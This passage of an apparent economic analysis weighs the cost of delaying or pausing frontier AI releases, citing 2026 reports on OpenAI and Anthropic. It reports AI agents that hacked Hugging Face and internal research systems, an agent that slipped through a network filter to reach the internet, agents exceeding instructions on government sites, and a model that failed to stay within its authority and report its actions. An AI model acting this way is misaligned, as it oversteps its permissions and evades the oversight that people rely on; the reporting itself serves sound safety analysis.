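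The second term of the formula could easily be larger than the first. If a delay drives away customers who provide 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue, and they stay away for half a year, the company loses about $118 million, which is more than the $90 million in extra sales it would lose from a two-week delay.

No public figures show how many customers leave when a launch slips. The closest case is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, when companies hurried to switch to rivals, but they had lost a product they were already using. The slowdown in Anthropic's growth, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, is weaker evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that rivals' models had improved relative to Anthropic's, but he also mentions complaints about how Fable handles customers' data and the possibility that demand is seasonal.

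Data from Vercel, a platform for software developers, suggest that customers switch models much more readily for some work than for other work. Open models handled 13% of Vercel's text traffic in April and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Prices also changed, with OpenAI cutting its prices by 80% in July and Anthropic cutting the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

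As a group, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. With demand growing that fast, a delay of a week or two probably causes little lasting loss. A delay of several months, long enough for rivals to release two or three models, could be much more damaging.

### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) relays its account. Astra wrote better than OpenAI's earlier models and could finish harder tasks without help.

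Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard. That persistence seems to have caused part of the problem. Saachi Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and keeping the model within the limits of its task. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done.

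The timing was awkward, since OpenAI was to hold its annual developer conference the next day. OpenAI probably lost few sales, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and the company had added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The size of the loss depends largely on whether the decision was final. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay, which would cost OpenAI some weeks of extra revenue, while a cancellation would cost it all of that revenue until a successor arrives.

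Either way, the money spent correcting the model's behavior is a repair cost, because testing revealed the fault but did not cause it. With fewer tests, OpenAI might have had to fix the same fault after paying customers had started using the model.

### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI also stopped training twice that summer and autumn, and neither stop was part of the usual tests before a launch.

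| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in hacking | An agent in training got past a block on internet access on 20 September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | 11 days, until 1 October |

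OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, but the disruption had begun on 20 July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down a service it used for training that day, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. Staff then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. They moved safety and alignment work to new, more secure environments first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

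IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes the second incident, in which the agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it looked for other ways to search, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company gave up training that model altogether, although the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

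The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the pause to different incidents, in which agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. OpenAI's report attributes the pause to the network gap, an explanation that fits the repairs better. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate decision, since that model was not involved.

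OpenAI says that tighter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. If the pauses had left 100,000 GPUs idle at $3.6 million a day, the two-week pause would have cost about $50 million and the 11-day pause about $40 million. These estimates are high, because smaller runs continued during the first pause and OpenAI could have used some of the chips for other work. But even a quarter of either amount would be more than the calculated yearly cost of testing eight releases.

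Most of that money paid for repairs to the systems in which OpenAI trains and tests its models. The company would have needed those repairs even if it had never released the models, so the money doesn't belong in the price of pre-deployment testing. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from those systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Corrected versions of Brotli have since come out, so other companies benefited from work that OpenAI paid for.

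The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

### The price of finding out late

Skipping a week of testing can cost a developer more than it saves if the model later has to be withdrawn. A developer of Anthropic's size would lose about $407 million if it withdrew a model for three weeks, assuming the model brings in 30% of revenue and half of that spending stops or goes to rivals. If an extra week of testing costs $45 million, it pays for itself when it lowers the chance of such a withdrawal by 11 percentage points. If the new model adds only 1% to revenue, the week costs $9 million and needs to lower that chance by only about 2 points.

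An ordinary extra week of testing might not achieve the 11 points. Testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours and still missed the weakness that led to its withdrawal. A week spent investigating a specific doubt, such as a score outside the forecast range, is more likely to be worth the money.

The calculation covers only the developer's own losses. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations had to spend time checking their systems. An incident can also hurt other AI companies. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer that considers only its own revenue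 will therefore test less than is best for everyone else.

Anthropic also acknowledged that new models could develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### Slowing down alone or together

The argument against delaying alone is that customers and influence go to the next developer to launch, which may be less careful. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that Anthropic weakened this promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the others in front. In mid-August the company said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)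 contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to stop, and noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The contrast faded when Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own before the end of the month.

In September the heads of both companies, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development across the industry. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if its rivals do too, though it will host outside evaluators whatever they do. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

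Their position fits the formula. If every developer waits a week, none loses customers to a rival, so the second term drops to zero. The first term shrinks too, because some of the extra revenue from a new model comes from other companies' customers. A shared delay therefore costs each company much less than delaying alone for the same time.

But OpenAI's experience suggests that it is easy to overestimate how much a delay alone costs. OpenAI began both of its training pauses and postponed GPT-6 Astra in the third quarter, yet Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic was the one that struggled in those months. One quarter is too short to be sure, because a training pause may not affect sales until the next model arrives late.

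President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, telling reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". But a large lead is also a reason American companies could wait. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by four months, and a shared delay of two or three weeks would use up less than a fifth of that gap.
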